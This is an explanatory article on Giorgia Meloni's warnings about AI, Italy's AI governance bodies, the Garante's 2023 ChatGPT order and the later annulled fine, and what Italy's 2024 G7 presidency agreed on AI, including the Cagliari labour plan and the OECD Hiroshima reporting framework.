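# Giorgia Meloni's warnings about AI and Italy's G7 AI agenda

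## Giorgia Meloni and who makes AI policy in her government

Giorgia Meloni, Prime Minister of Italy since October 2022, has made artificial intelligence (AI) a recurring theme of her premiership. Since 2023 she has warned in speeches that it may replace human intellect. She put AI on the agenda of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, when Italy chaired it in 2024, and in 2025 parliament passed her government's national AI law. She usually calls her aim "human-centred AI", meaning AI that serves people and stays under their control.

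Meloni was born in Rome in 1977 and entered politics in 1992 through the Italian Social Movement, a party that admirers of Mussolini founded after the Second World War. She won a seat in parliament in 2006, served as youth minister under Silvio Berlusconi from 2008 to 2011, helped found Brothers of Italy in 2012 and has led the party since 2014. Her right-wing coalition consists of Brothers of Italy, Matteo Salvini's League, Forza Italia (Berlusconi's old party) and a small centrist group. Italian governments have lasted about 14 months on average, according to Xinhua's *Meloni government becomes Italy's longest-serving since establishment of republic* (2026). Hers reached 1,413 days in early September 2026, breaking Berlusconi's record. ABC News' *Italy weighs the results as Giorgia Meloni's government sets a longevity record* (2026) calls it the longest uninterrupted government since the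 war. Heuzé's *La méthode Meloni* (2026) puts the next general election in October 2027, unless Meloni brings it forward to May.

### Who decides what

Italy has no ministry for AI. Most of the work is done in the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the prime minister's own office, which has departments under undersecretaries (junior ministers). The most important undersecretary for AI policy is Alessio Butti, who is responsible for the department for digital transformation. His department set up the group of experts who drafted the national AI strategy, and Butti represented the government when two Senate committees considered amendments to the AI bill (Senato della Repubblica, 2024). He was still responsible for technological innovation in late October 2026, when Adnkronos' *Innovazione, Butti* (2026) quoted him on the need for laws and sanctions that make clear what people may do with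 technology.

A second undersecretary, Alberto Barachini, is responsible for information and publishing. His part of AI policy is limited to the technology's effects on newspapers and journalism.

The industry ministry, formally the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, is separate from the prime minister's office. It has a say in AI as a matter of industrial policy, and one of its officials sits on the committee now updating the national strategy, but Butti's department convenes that committee.

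Meloni announces her government's general AI policy herself and presents it abroad. In the Italian Government's *President Meloni's video message to the event 'L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia'* (2024), she said that her government was drafting a law to add to the European rules and was looking for a body to act as the authority on AI. It later chose two, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). She also promised €1 billion of investment through Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, the state-controlled lender, and its venture capital arm. The money, the bill and the strategy were all handled in or close to her office, so it is fair to judge her on them.

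The EU, however, decides much of Italy's AI policy. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, also known as foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state. The Italian government must name the authorities that enforce it and can add rules where the Act leaves room, but cannot rewrite it.

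The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group has no founding treaty and no power to make law. Each year one member holds the presidency, sets the agenda and hosts the summit and the ministers' meetings. Italy held the presidency in 2024, and the ambassador Mariangela Zappia told a symposium at the Italian Embassy in Washington (2024) that Meloni had put AI at the centre of it. Meloni inherited the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had begun under Japan's presidency in 2023. It had already produced a voluntary Code of Conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

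### The Garante and the ChatGPT ban

The best-known Italian act on AI from Meloni's first year in office came from the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority, not from her government. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and Parliament elects its four-member board.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante's president issued order no. 112 under an urgency procedure. The board ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The leak had prompted the inquiry, but the grounds of the order went well beyond it. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four:

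- OpenAI gave no proper notice to the people whose data it collected.
- It had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts, which made the processing inaccurate.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13.

The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated, and gave the company 20 days to explain itself. OpenAI then cut off Italian users itself, so "ban" describes the order only loosely.

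Salvini, who is transport minister and one of Meloni's two deputy prime ministers, objected to the Garante's ban on ChatGPT. On Instagram he called it "disproportionate" and "hypocritical", since privacy problems affect nearly all online services. iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* reports that the Garante declined to comment and that no other Western country had yet acted against an AI chatbot. Futurism's *AI Italiano* reports that Salvini later told the Foreign Press Association in Rome that young people and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work, and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it. He had no power to lift the order, so the episode reveals little about Meloni's own policy. If anything, the one senior minister who spoke up wanted less regulation than the Garante did.

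Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement dated 12 April, listed the conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. The company had to publish a clear notice about its use of data and show it to Italian users before they registered. It had to stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and rely on either consent or "legitimate interest", a separate ground in the GDPR. It had to let anyone, user or not, have false information about them corrected or deleted, and object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI had to ask users their age at once, but had until 30 September to build a system that would keep out under-13s, and older minors without a parent's consent. The Garante also wanted a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May.

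ChatGPT came back on 28 April. By then OpenAI had widened its privacy policy and given users across Europe a form to opt out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The age checks and the campaign were still outstanding.

The investigation continued for another year and a half. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The authority announced the fine on 20 December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* lists the missing legal basis for training and insufficient transparency as the main reasons. The decision also covered the March 2023 leak that OpenAI had not reported to the Garante, the absence of age checks, and the publicity campaign that OpenAI had not carried out as ordered.

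On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the fine, ruling that the Garante had no competence to take it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU answers to a single lead authority, in the country where it is established, for processing that crosses borders. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no EU establishment, so every national authority could act against it. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator formally recognised on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its case for a fine. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision. The Garante reached its decision nine months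 after the Irish recognition, when the case had already moved to the Irish regulator.

The Garante replied that the rule covered only ongoing infringements. It had sent that part of the file to Dublin and kept only the infringements that had ended before February 2024. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) adds that, in practice, a court would have to examine what the company had done before it could know which authority had the right to investigate.

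OpenAI won on jurisdiction alone. The court did not rule on whether the company had broken privacy law, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects those questions to pass to the Irish authority. The annulment also did not affect the emergency order of 2023. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out that OpenAI had no lead authority in Europe at that time and that the Garante was within its rights to issue the order.

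### Amato, Benanti and two bodies of experts

Two groups have advised Meloni's office on AI. They are easy to confuse, partly because the same friar has served on both.

One is a commission on AI and information in Barachini's publishing department, which journalists usually call the Algorithms Commission. Its first president, in 2023, was Giuliano Amato, then 85, a former prime minister and former president of the Constitutional Court. Emma Pavanelli, a member of parliament, criticized the choice as a "dinosaur-ocracy". Fox News, citing *The Telegraph*, reported that nobody had told Meloni about the appointment and that she was "irritated" by it.

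Amato resigned on 5 January 2024, the day after Meloni's new-year press conference. Agasso (2024) attributes his departure to a clash between them. Amato explained his resignation to *Corriere della Sera* by saying that the commission belonged to the prime minister's office and that his appointment had not been her idea. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi funzione guida e il suo oscuro perimetro di azione* (2024) also interprets his remarks to mean that he left much more because of her criticism of him than over anything technical. These accounts show no sign of a disagreement about AI.

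Barachini named Paolo Benanti as the successor within hours, according to ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024). Benanti is a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He advised Pope Francis on AI and was the only Italian on the United Nations' AI advisory body. The Italian embassy in Washington attributes his appointment to the commission to Meloni herself, which is consistent with the commission being part of her office.

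The committee has a narrow remit. In *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, Benanti says that it mainly studies AI's possible effects on the publishing industry, which he ties to journalism's role in sustaining democracy. L'Indipendente complained in January 2024 that the committee's work risked overlapping with that of other bodies and had had little visible effect on legislation. Some of the confusion comes from the name. The minutes of the Commissione parlamentare vigilanza Rai (2024), the parliamentary committee that oversees the public broadcaster, list Benanti as president of the "committee for artificial intelligence", which suggests a much wider remit.

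The other group, the committee that drafted the national AI strategy, had the wider job. AgID (2023) presented the committee in November 2023. It had thirteen members and sat under Butti's department, with Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria, as coordinator. Benanti was an ordinary member, so he was already advising the government two months before he replaced Amato as chair of the first group. Meloni thanked the committee in March 2024, when she called its document a starting point for the government's work and said that the planned law would draw on it.

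In June 2026 a new committee began updating the strategy. It again has thirteen members, with Greco in charge and Benanti among them. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* lists officials from the industry, defence and university ministries, which are now represented alongside the academics. The committee drafts the update for the government, which makes the decisions.

### Algorethics and the Rome Call

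Benanti's vocabulary matters here as much as his posts. "Algorethics" is the idea that people should build ethical limits into algorithms themselves, instead of only regulating their use afterwards. The Italian form, *algoretica*, appears in the subtitle of Benanti's 2018 book *Oracoli*. Meloni used the word at the United Nations in September 2023, and some accounts have since wrongly credited her with it. Digital Watch's *Italian PM and Pope to address AI ethics at G7*, for instance, says she coined it there.

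The word also appears in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of principles. According to Fortune Italia's *La fabbrica AI di San Pietro*, the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, created the text, and Benanti leads the foundation that promotes it, which Pope Francis set up. Signatories accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Cisco have signed, as have public bodies and, in 2023, representatives of the Abrahamic religions. Signing creates no legal duty. Benanti told Fortune Italia that trying to agree on a more specific text slows the work, and that the open task was to apply the principles to the large language models that had arrived since 2020.

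## What Meloni warns of and what she proposes

Meloni has made much the same argument about AI since 2023. She says that earlier machines replaced physical work, while AI replaces thinking. She warns that professionals and the middle class will lose most from this and that wealth will collect in fewer hands. She also argues that democracy cannot work when people are unable to tell true from false, and that the rules must be global because no country can deal with these problems alone. Most of this was already in her September 2023 speech to the United Nations General Assembly, where she also called for "algorethics", or ethics for algorithms. Her warning about truth and her demand for binding rules became prominent later.

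### Intellect instead of muscle

Meloni (2024) set out the first step in *President Meloni’s video message to the AI Seoul Summit*. The May 2024 summit was the follow-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which she had attended the previous November. She argued that earlier progress made people better at what they did. She said that machines had replaced people mainly in physical work, and that those people could move to intellectual and organisational jobs. With generative AI, she warned, "it is exactly our intellect that risks being replaced."

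A farm worker replaced by a tractor could, at least in principle, become a clerk, or the farm worker's children could. If AI does the clerk's work too, there is no obvious job to move up to, which is why Meloni talks of workers becoming "useless" and not just changing jobs. She had drawn the same contrast between physical work and intellect two months earlier, in her March 2024 message on the national strategy, but without the warning about useless workers. In 2026 she repeated both the contrast and the warning.

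The history is a bit oversimplified. Calculators, spreadsheets and accounting software have been taking over mental work for decades, and most office jobs mix tasks that AI does well with tasks that it does badly. Machines also still cannot do plenty of physical work, such as nursing or plumbing. People who lose office jobs might move into that work, perhaps on lower pay, which would be bad for the middle class but would not make them useless.

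### Who loses, and what she would do for them

In the Seoul message, Meloni said that AI would hit even the most highly skilled professionals if governments left it unmanaged. She warned that wealth could become even more concentrated and that the middle classes, which she called the backbone of society, could disappear. She had also raised the jobs question at her new-year press conference that January.

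Her message to the "AI and Work" conference is a little milder than her 2024 warning about the disappearance of the middle class. The Labour Ministry held the event in Rome on 27 February 2026, according to Almawave's *AI and work* (2026), a notice from an Italian AI company that took part. Decode39's *PM Meloni* quotes her as warning there of a "progressive impoverishment" of the middle class. Both warnings describe what happens if nobody governs the process.

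She also told the conference what her government would do. 9colonne describes three lines of action:

- Skills: training and retraining for young people and adults, together with leading companies, to close the gap between what employers need and what workers can do.
- Job quality: using AI to make work safer and better organised, and to take over repetitive tasks.
- Rules: transparent algorithms, data protection, non-discrimination, and protection of copyright and human creativity.

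These policies are sensible, but they don't match her diagnosis well. Retraining helps if there are other skilled jobs to move into, and her first premise is that AI is taking over skilled work in general. If retraining will be enough, then AI is more like earlier technologies than she says. None of the three measures would do much about the concentration of wealth either, and she still worries about it. Radiocor's *AI*, a wire report of 12 October 2026, says she told Assolombarda, the Lombardy employers' association, that AI could concentrate wealth "much more". In the same speech she was optimistic about AI in manufacturing, where she sees an opportunity for Italy.

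### Has it started to happen?

Any job losses from AI are not visible in Italy's overall employment figures. On 23 May 2026, Meloni told a labour festival in Rome that employment had reached a record. LaPresse (2026) quotes her figures: 1.2 million more permanent employees, 550,000 fewer people in precarious work, the number of women in work above 10 million for the first time, and the lowest unemployment rates ever recorded, both overall and among young people. Her labour minister, Marina Calderone, said that permanent hires of young people rose by more than 40% in 2025 compared with 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Calderone*.

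Politicians chose these figures to show the government in a good light, and nobody compiled them to measure AI's effects. They cover the whole workforce, so growth in tourism or construction could easily hide a fall in hiring at law firms or translation agencies. The figure for young people counts new contracts, not the number of people in work. The middle class can also become poorer while everyone keeps a job, if pay falls behind. Still, a record level of employment would be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already made large numbers of Italians useless.

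There is little Italian research on this specific question. INAPP, the public institute that studies labour policy, wrote in an earlier policy brief that, despite numerous studies, there was still no shared view of how the new technologies would affect employment. It was also unsure how much they would raise productivity. The government set up an observatory on AI and work, led by Benanti, under the 2025 AI law, but Calderone was only about to appoint its members at the end of February 2026, according to Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (2026).

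Two foreign studies of the occupations most exposed to AI reached different results. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 such occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either by the end of 2024, and it ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same jobs had not seen a similar fall.

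The American result gives Meloni some support, but the people who lose out are those trying to enter the professions, while she usually talks about professionals already there. It is also a correlation, and other things changed in those years, such as interest rates and hiring in the technology industry. Both studies stop before the much more capable models of 2026, so they can't establish what will happen next. For now, her warning about the middle class is a forecast that the Italian data neither confirm nor come close to ruling out.

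### True, false and the deepfake case

Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead* lists "degraded democracies" among the risks Meloni described to her government colleagues in 2023, along with job losses and rivalry between states. Her argument about democracy was more definite by 11 June 2026, when she told the Senate that democracy is at risk in a world where people can no longer tell what is true, according to Radiocor's *AI*. She was answering Matteo Renzi, a former prime minister who now leads a small opposition party, and she pointed out that her cabinet had discussed decrees on AI the day before.

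She made the same point later that month at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Secolo d'Italia's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech* (2026) reports that she began with an experiment to show her audience how hard it has become to tell a human from a machine. Rossi's *AI, l’avvertimento di Meloni. Difesa della persona con regole globali* (2026) quotes her as saying that living without distinguishing true from false means giving up the basis of democracy. She added that there is a duty to protect people's dignity from deepfakes, which are images, sound or video made or altered with AI to pass for real.

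Meloni has been a target herself. In 2020, two years before she took office, someone put her face on the bodies of women in pornographic videos and posted them on an American website. Police traced the phone used to upload them, and a 40-year-old man and his 73-year-old father were accused of defamation in Sassari, Sardinia. In 2024 Meloni sought €100,000 in damages, which her lawyer called symbolic and said she would donate to a fund for women who had suffered male violence. The court summoned her to testify that July, with no verdict yet.

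This is a strong example of the harm to dignity and a weaker one of the harm to democracy. The videos could humiliate her even if every viewer knew they were fake, so a label saying "made with AI" would not have helped much. The police found their suspects through a phone, and the accusation relied on an older offence, since Italy only made harmful deepfakes a separate crime in 2025. A fake speech by a candidate, released the day before a vote, would be closer to her argument about truth, and a reliable label could make a real difference in that case.

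### From global governance to binding rules

Meloni was arguing for global rules before her UN speech. Decode39's *Meloni calls for global AI governance ahead of Rome-led G-7* summarises an interview she gave to the Italian channel Sky TG24 in July 2023, after meeting President Biden in Washington. She compared AI to globalisation, which governments had left unchecked and then had to catch up with. If they did the same with AI, she said, the damage might be "irrecoverable". She thought national measures would have little effect on their own, but that AI moves much faster than international politics. She had discussed the issue with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and with Elon Musk, who "has not helped to reassure me".

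The slowness of international politics has remained a difficulty, and for a long time Meloni was vague about what global governance would consist of. At Seoul she wanted common mechanisms that would respect each country's approach, and she asked companies to focus on managing risk, accountability and transparency. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote before the Apulia summit of 2024 that the G7's voluntary rules suited Meloni's "seemingly conflicted views on technology".

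The Evian speech went further. *La Stampa*, a Turin newspaper, printed it on 14 September 2026, which led some readers to take it for a new article. Euronews' *Dibattito sui limiti dell'AI* (2026) makes clear that she had given it in June. It contained four main proposals:

- Traceability: binding global standards that would let people trace content back to the AI that generated it.
- Digital identity: systems that certify who someone is online.
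- Autonomous agents: rules on who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own.
- Work: global standards to protect jobs and workers.

The first two proposals belong together because traceability marks what is fake and certified identity marks what is real. Traceability has an obvious weakness, since a person who wants to deceive will look for a tool that leaves no mark. That is a good reason to make the standard global and binding, although even then someone could strip out the marks or run an old model at home. Certified identity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detecting fakes. However, it would remove some anonymity online, which matters to whistleblowers and dissidents as well as to trolls.

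The proposal on agents is the newest. When Meloni started talking about AI in 2023, the public knew it mostly as a chatbot that answered questions. An agent can send messages, spend money or change files, and it may not be obvious whether the user, the company that deployed it or the model's developer should answer for a mistake. *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette in guardia* (Spadaro, 2026) connects this part of the speech to her idea of "human sovereignty", which means that people keep the power to decide. Her standards on jobs are the least specific of the four, and it is hard to imagine what a binding global rule on jobs would look like.

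### Would rules weaken the West?

Critics of regulation say that if democracies restrict their companies with rules, China and other authoritarian states will overtake them. According to Rossi, Meloni responded at Evian by asking whether the West would keep its lead even without such rules. She argued that AI is above all "a multiplier of data", and that authoritarian states may have more data to process in the long run because they lack the privacy laws that democracies have.

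The argument gives democracies a reason to seek global rules early, while they are ahead and have something to bargain with. But if privacy law holds democracies back, one could just as well conclude that they should loosen it. And if regimes gain from having no such rules, it is unclear why they would sign up to them. Meloni needs a further reason for them to do so, such as a shared fear of accidents or access to Western technology in return.

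Rossi also doubts that data matters as much as she suggests. He thinks power in AI depends on the whole "stack", from chips and data centres to the models and the industries that use them. A country with huge amounts of data and no advanced chips can't do much with it. Events at the Evian summit supported this point. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported that French President Emmanuel Macron hoped for wider access to leading American models, among them Anthropic's Mythos. France and its neighbours have plenty of data, but they were asking the Americans for models.

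Privacy law may still make a small difference, for example in medicine or surveillance, where the best data is personal. But Meloni's reply leaves out too much to serve as a general account of who will win.

### Catholic and conservative roots

Much of Meloni's language comes from Catholic social teaching, including its emphasis on keeping the person at the centre, human dignity and the need for moral limits on technology. She has been open about this. When she announced in April 2024 that Pope Francis would come to the G7, she said that Italy wanted to build on the Holy See's work on the Rome Call, according to ANSA (2024). After Francis spoke in Apulia, she called his words an inspiration for every leader there, ANSA also reported.

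His successor, Leo XIV, has given the subject even more weight. Soon after his election in May 2025, he explained that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with workers in the industrial revolution, and that AI now raised similar questions about dignity and labour. In 2026 he published an encyclical, the most solemn kind of papal letter, which Rossi describes as a defence of humanity against robots. *L'IA arriva al G7* (Santucci, 2026) reported that bishops' conferences appealed to the G7 leaders in his name, just before Evian, to govern AI properly. Meloni had set out most of her ideas by the end of 2023, so they can't have come from the encyclical. But when she calls for a "moral compass" and a "technological humanism", as she did at Evian, many Italian Catholics will have heard something similar from the Pope.

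The conservative side of her warnings is easier to miss. Her complaint that elites let loose globalisation and hurt ordinary people is standard on the nationalist right, as is her concern for the middle class as the backbone of the nation. In a well-known speech in Verona in 2019, she accused her opponents of wanting to strip people of family and national identity until they were only numbers and perfect consumers. Her fear of "useless" workers is arguably a version of the same thought, with technology rather than her political opponents as the threat.

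Meloni built her career on defending national sovereignty, which is in some tension with her call for binding AI rules set above the national level. She seems to think a single state is too weak to protect its people from AI. The phrase "human sovereignty" suits this argument because it lets her keep the word "sovereignty" while changing who is sovereign.

### Sunak and Macron

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, had different concerns from Meloni. In a speech in October 2023 he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that criminals could use it for fraud and cyberattacks. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of it altogether. In response, he set up a government institute to test the most powerful models, arguing that companies should not be left to assess their own, and said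 that Britain would not rush to regulate. He was fairly relaxed about jobs and preferred to describe AI as a co-pilot.

Meloni praised the safety-testing agreement reached at Bletchley, but tests can't do much about her main concerns. Sunak warns of models that malfunction or are misused, while most of the dangers Meloni describes come from AI that works as its makers intended. For example, a model could pass every bioweapons test and still do an accountant's job for a fraction of the salary.

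Macron's main concern has been that Europe will depend on AI made elsewhere. He criticised the EU AI Act in December 2023, while the EU was still settling its details, because he thought Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 he announced €109 billion of investment in France, most of it private money for data centres. Meloni had promised €1 billion through a state-controlled lender the year before. The sums measure different things, but they give some idea of how much more Macron has emphasised building capacity.

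Macron has since moved towards regulation, at least for the most advanced models. At the end of the Evian summit he called for better rules to keep these models away from authoritarian regimes and others who might threaten Europe's security, according to Radiocor's *G7*. He also warned democracies against refusing to cooperate with one another. Macron and Meloni both use authoritarian states as an argument for regulation, but he worries that such states will get hold of Western models, while she worries that they will have more data than the West.

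## What Italy's G7 presidency agreed on AI and what came of it

Italy's G7 presidency produced an action plan on work, a development project aimed mainly at Africa, and a voluntary reporting system for companies. It produced no AI rules that bind governments or companies. The reporting system has lasted best and was still growing in late 2026.

### Why Italy chose AI

Meloni described some of her concerns about AI in her message to the Seoul summit, a few weeks before she hosted the G7. Apart from jobs, she was worried about rivalry between states. She argued that AI gives an advantage to whoever controls it, and that both the race for that advantage and the gap between winners and losers can cause conflict. Jobs had also been central to her meeting with President Biden at the White House on 1 March 2024, according to the Italian Embassy in Washington.

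Italy was a slightly odd country to lead on AI because, as CEPA pointed out, it was struggling to digitalise and had few software champions. Butti argued that Italy could set an example by using AI to catch up while making sure small firms survived. CEPA also thought Meloni wanted the G7, rather than China or Russia, to export its approach to the Global South. This helps explain why Italy's proposals focused so much on small firms, public offices and Africa.

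### March: Verona and Trento

Butti and the industry minister, Adolfo Urso, chaired the first ministerial meeting on 14 and 15 March. In their declaration, the G7 (2024) industry and technology ministers ordered several pieces of work:

- A toolkit to help governments use AI in the public sector, to be ready before Italy's presidency ended.
- A report on how companies adopt AI, especially small ones, by the end of the year.
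- A way to monitor the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, with help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. This had no deadline.
- A comparison of the members' digital identity systems, also with the OECD and without a deadline.

Most of this is paperwork that the ministers assigned to their own officials and the OECD. Only the third item calls for action by AI developers, and it covers only those that sign up "on a voluntary basis". The ministers also accepted that policy instruments could differ between members, so no member had to change its laws. In 2024 the G7's work on digital identity was only meant to find out what its members' systems had in common. Two years later, Meloni called for certified identity online.

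### June: the Pope at Borgo Egnazia

Meloni had told the Seoul summit that Pope Francis would make "a decisive contribution" to a regulatory, ethical and cultural framework for AI. On 14 June, at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Apulia, he became the first pope to take part in a G7 summit, speaking at the session for guests from outside the group. Meloni told the guests in her opening address that the G7 would never accept the idea of "West against the rest" (Italian Government, *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'*, 2024).

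The full text of his speech is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). His main argument depends on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose between options by applying fixed criteria or statistics. Deciding also requires the wisdom to weigh what is at stake for people, which Francis thought only humans could do. Unlike a knife, which does nothing until someone picks it up, AI can adapt to its task and make choices that its user did not make. He concluded that people must keep control over those choices.

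His best example was software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, which some judges use when considering home confinement. The software may draw on data such as ethnic origin or credit rating, and so repeat old prejudices. It also can't allow for the possibility that this particular prisoner will change.

Francis applied the same reasoning to war. He asked governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", adding, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He recommended the Rome Call for AI Ethics and algorethics, arguing that people who can't agree on one set of values may still agree on some principles. He ended by defending politics, which he said had to create the conditions for using AI well.

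Some Catholics were disappointed by Francis's speech. Fontana (2024), in *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa* ("a missed opportunity"), complained that it contained too much technical detail and based its ethics only on agreement, which would make human dignity depend on people's opinions and interests. The Church's alternative is natural law, the idea that some moral rules are part of human nature and do not change. Benedict XVI had used it when he wrote about technology in 2009. Fontana thought Francis's proposal would have been adequate from a politician, but expected more from a pope.

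Fontana goes too far in saying that Francis never spoke of God. The prepared text, which Francis shortened when he spoke, quotes Exodus on God's Spirit near the start and calls human creativity God-given. But it stops mentioning God when it turns to ethics and politics, and it never mentions natural law. I would not call that a mistake, because Francis was looking for principles that Narendra Modi, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Meloni could all accept.

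### What the leaders signed

The G7 leaders did not propose a ban on autonomous weapons, which was the Pope's most concrete request. In their communiqué (G7, 2024), they called for a framework for "responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged more states to endorse existing declarations on it. The AI section uses the term "human-centered" but doesn't mention algorethics or the Rome Call. Officials usually negotiate these texts well in advance, so a speech on the day was unlikely to change much.

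A few of the AI commitments had a clear next step. The leaders told their labour ministers to write an action plan on AI at work. They expected a trial of the system for monitoring the Code before the digital ministers met in October, and promised a "brand" to identify companies that took part. They also welcomed Italy's decision to set up an AI Hub for Sustainable Development and the public-sector toolkit, which was still in preparation.

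The other commitments are much looser. The leaders promised to "step up" coordination and encouraged competition authorities to monitor the AI industry. They imposed no obligations on companies and appointed no one to check whether governments kept their promises. *G7 focuses on threats to peace and security*, by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD, called the communiqué weak on labour.

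### September: the Cagliari plan

The labour ministers met in Cagliari, Sardinia, on 12 and 13 September and agreed the action plan, which forms part of the G7's *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024). The plan partly supports Meloni's view of AI, since it says generative models extend automation to "non-routine cognitive tasks". But it also notes little evidence so far of a net loss of jobs.

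Some of its ideas would significantly help workers. Employers would tell staff and applicants when they use AI, and would remain responsible for employment decisions even when an AI system makes them. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would get social protection and retraining. Labour inspectors could impose effective sanctions.

However, the plan offers "policy options for G7 members to consider" and sets no deadlines, so a government could consider every option without acting on any. The only check is a request for the OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, to report on progress, also with no date.

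The G7's official union and employer groups, L7 and B7, jointly welcomed the plan. In *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*, TUAC approved of the plan's support for consulting workers but of little else about the meeting. The civil society group, C7, worried in *G7 Labour and Employment* that the plan would remain "an appreciable declaration of intent" and wanted stronger legislation.

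In the Apulia communiqué, the G7 made a closely related promise to work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the workplace. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) puts compliance with this promise at 94%. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group gave each member +1, 0 or −1 for what it did between June 2024 and May 2025. Italy, five other countries and the EU got +1, and France got 0. The average is 0.88, which becomes 94% on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%.

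The score is less impressive than it sounds, because a member needs four "strong actions" for full marks, and these can include funding research, running training schemes or leading a summit on AI and work. It shows that governments were busy, but not whether workers were better off or whether the governments would have done the same things without the G7.

### Who checks the Code of Conduct

The promise to monitor the Hiroshima Code got further than the others. The OECD tested a draft reporting framework with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Butti chaired the last digital ministers' meeting of Italy's presidency at Cernobbio on 15 October, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima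 AI Reporting Framework*.

The original version had 39 questions in seven areas, such as how a company tests for risks, protects its systems and tells users that content comes from AI. A company must answer all the questions and declare that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the report in full, and the company must report again within 12 months. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered everything and that its links work, but they do not "assess or verify the substance of submissions".

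Companies that commit to the Code and complete a report get the brand that the leaders promised in Apulia. The OECD says the brand is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance. It can penalize a company by removing it from a web page if the company fails to report on time, gives false information or acts against what it reported. But the OECD doesn't check the substance of reports, so a journalist, whistleblower or competitor would probably have to bring a false one to its attention.

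As of late November, the OECD list shows 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, including two from a preparatory school in South Korea. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* confirms that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral are not on the list, although Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to report, according to the OECD (2026). The Japanese companies SoftBank and Preferred Networks made the same pledge but have not reported since April 2025, so they are well past the 12-month limit.

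No Italian organisation reported in 2025 or 2026, even though Italy's government steered the reporting system through the G7. France went from no reports in 2025 to ten in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency, which suggests that a host government can recruit companies if it tries.

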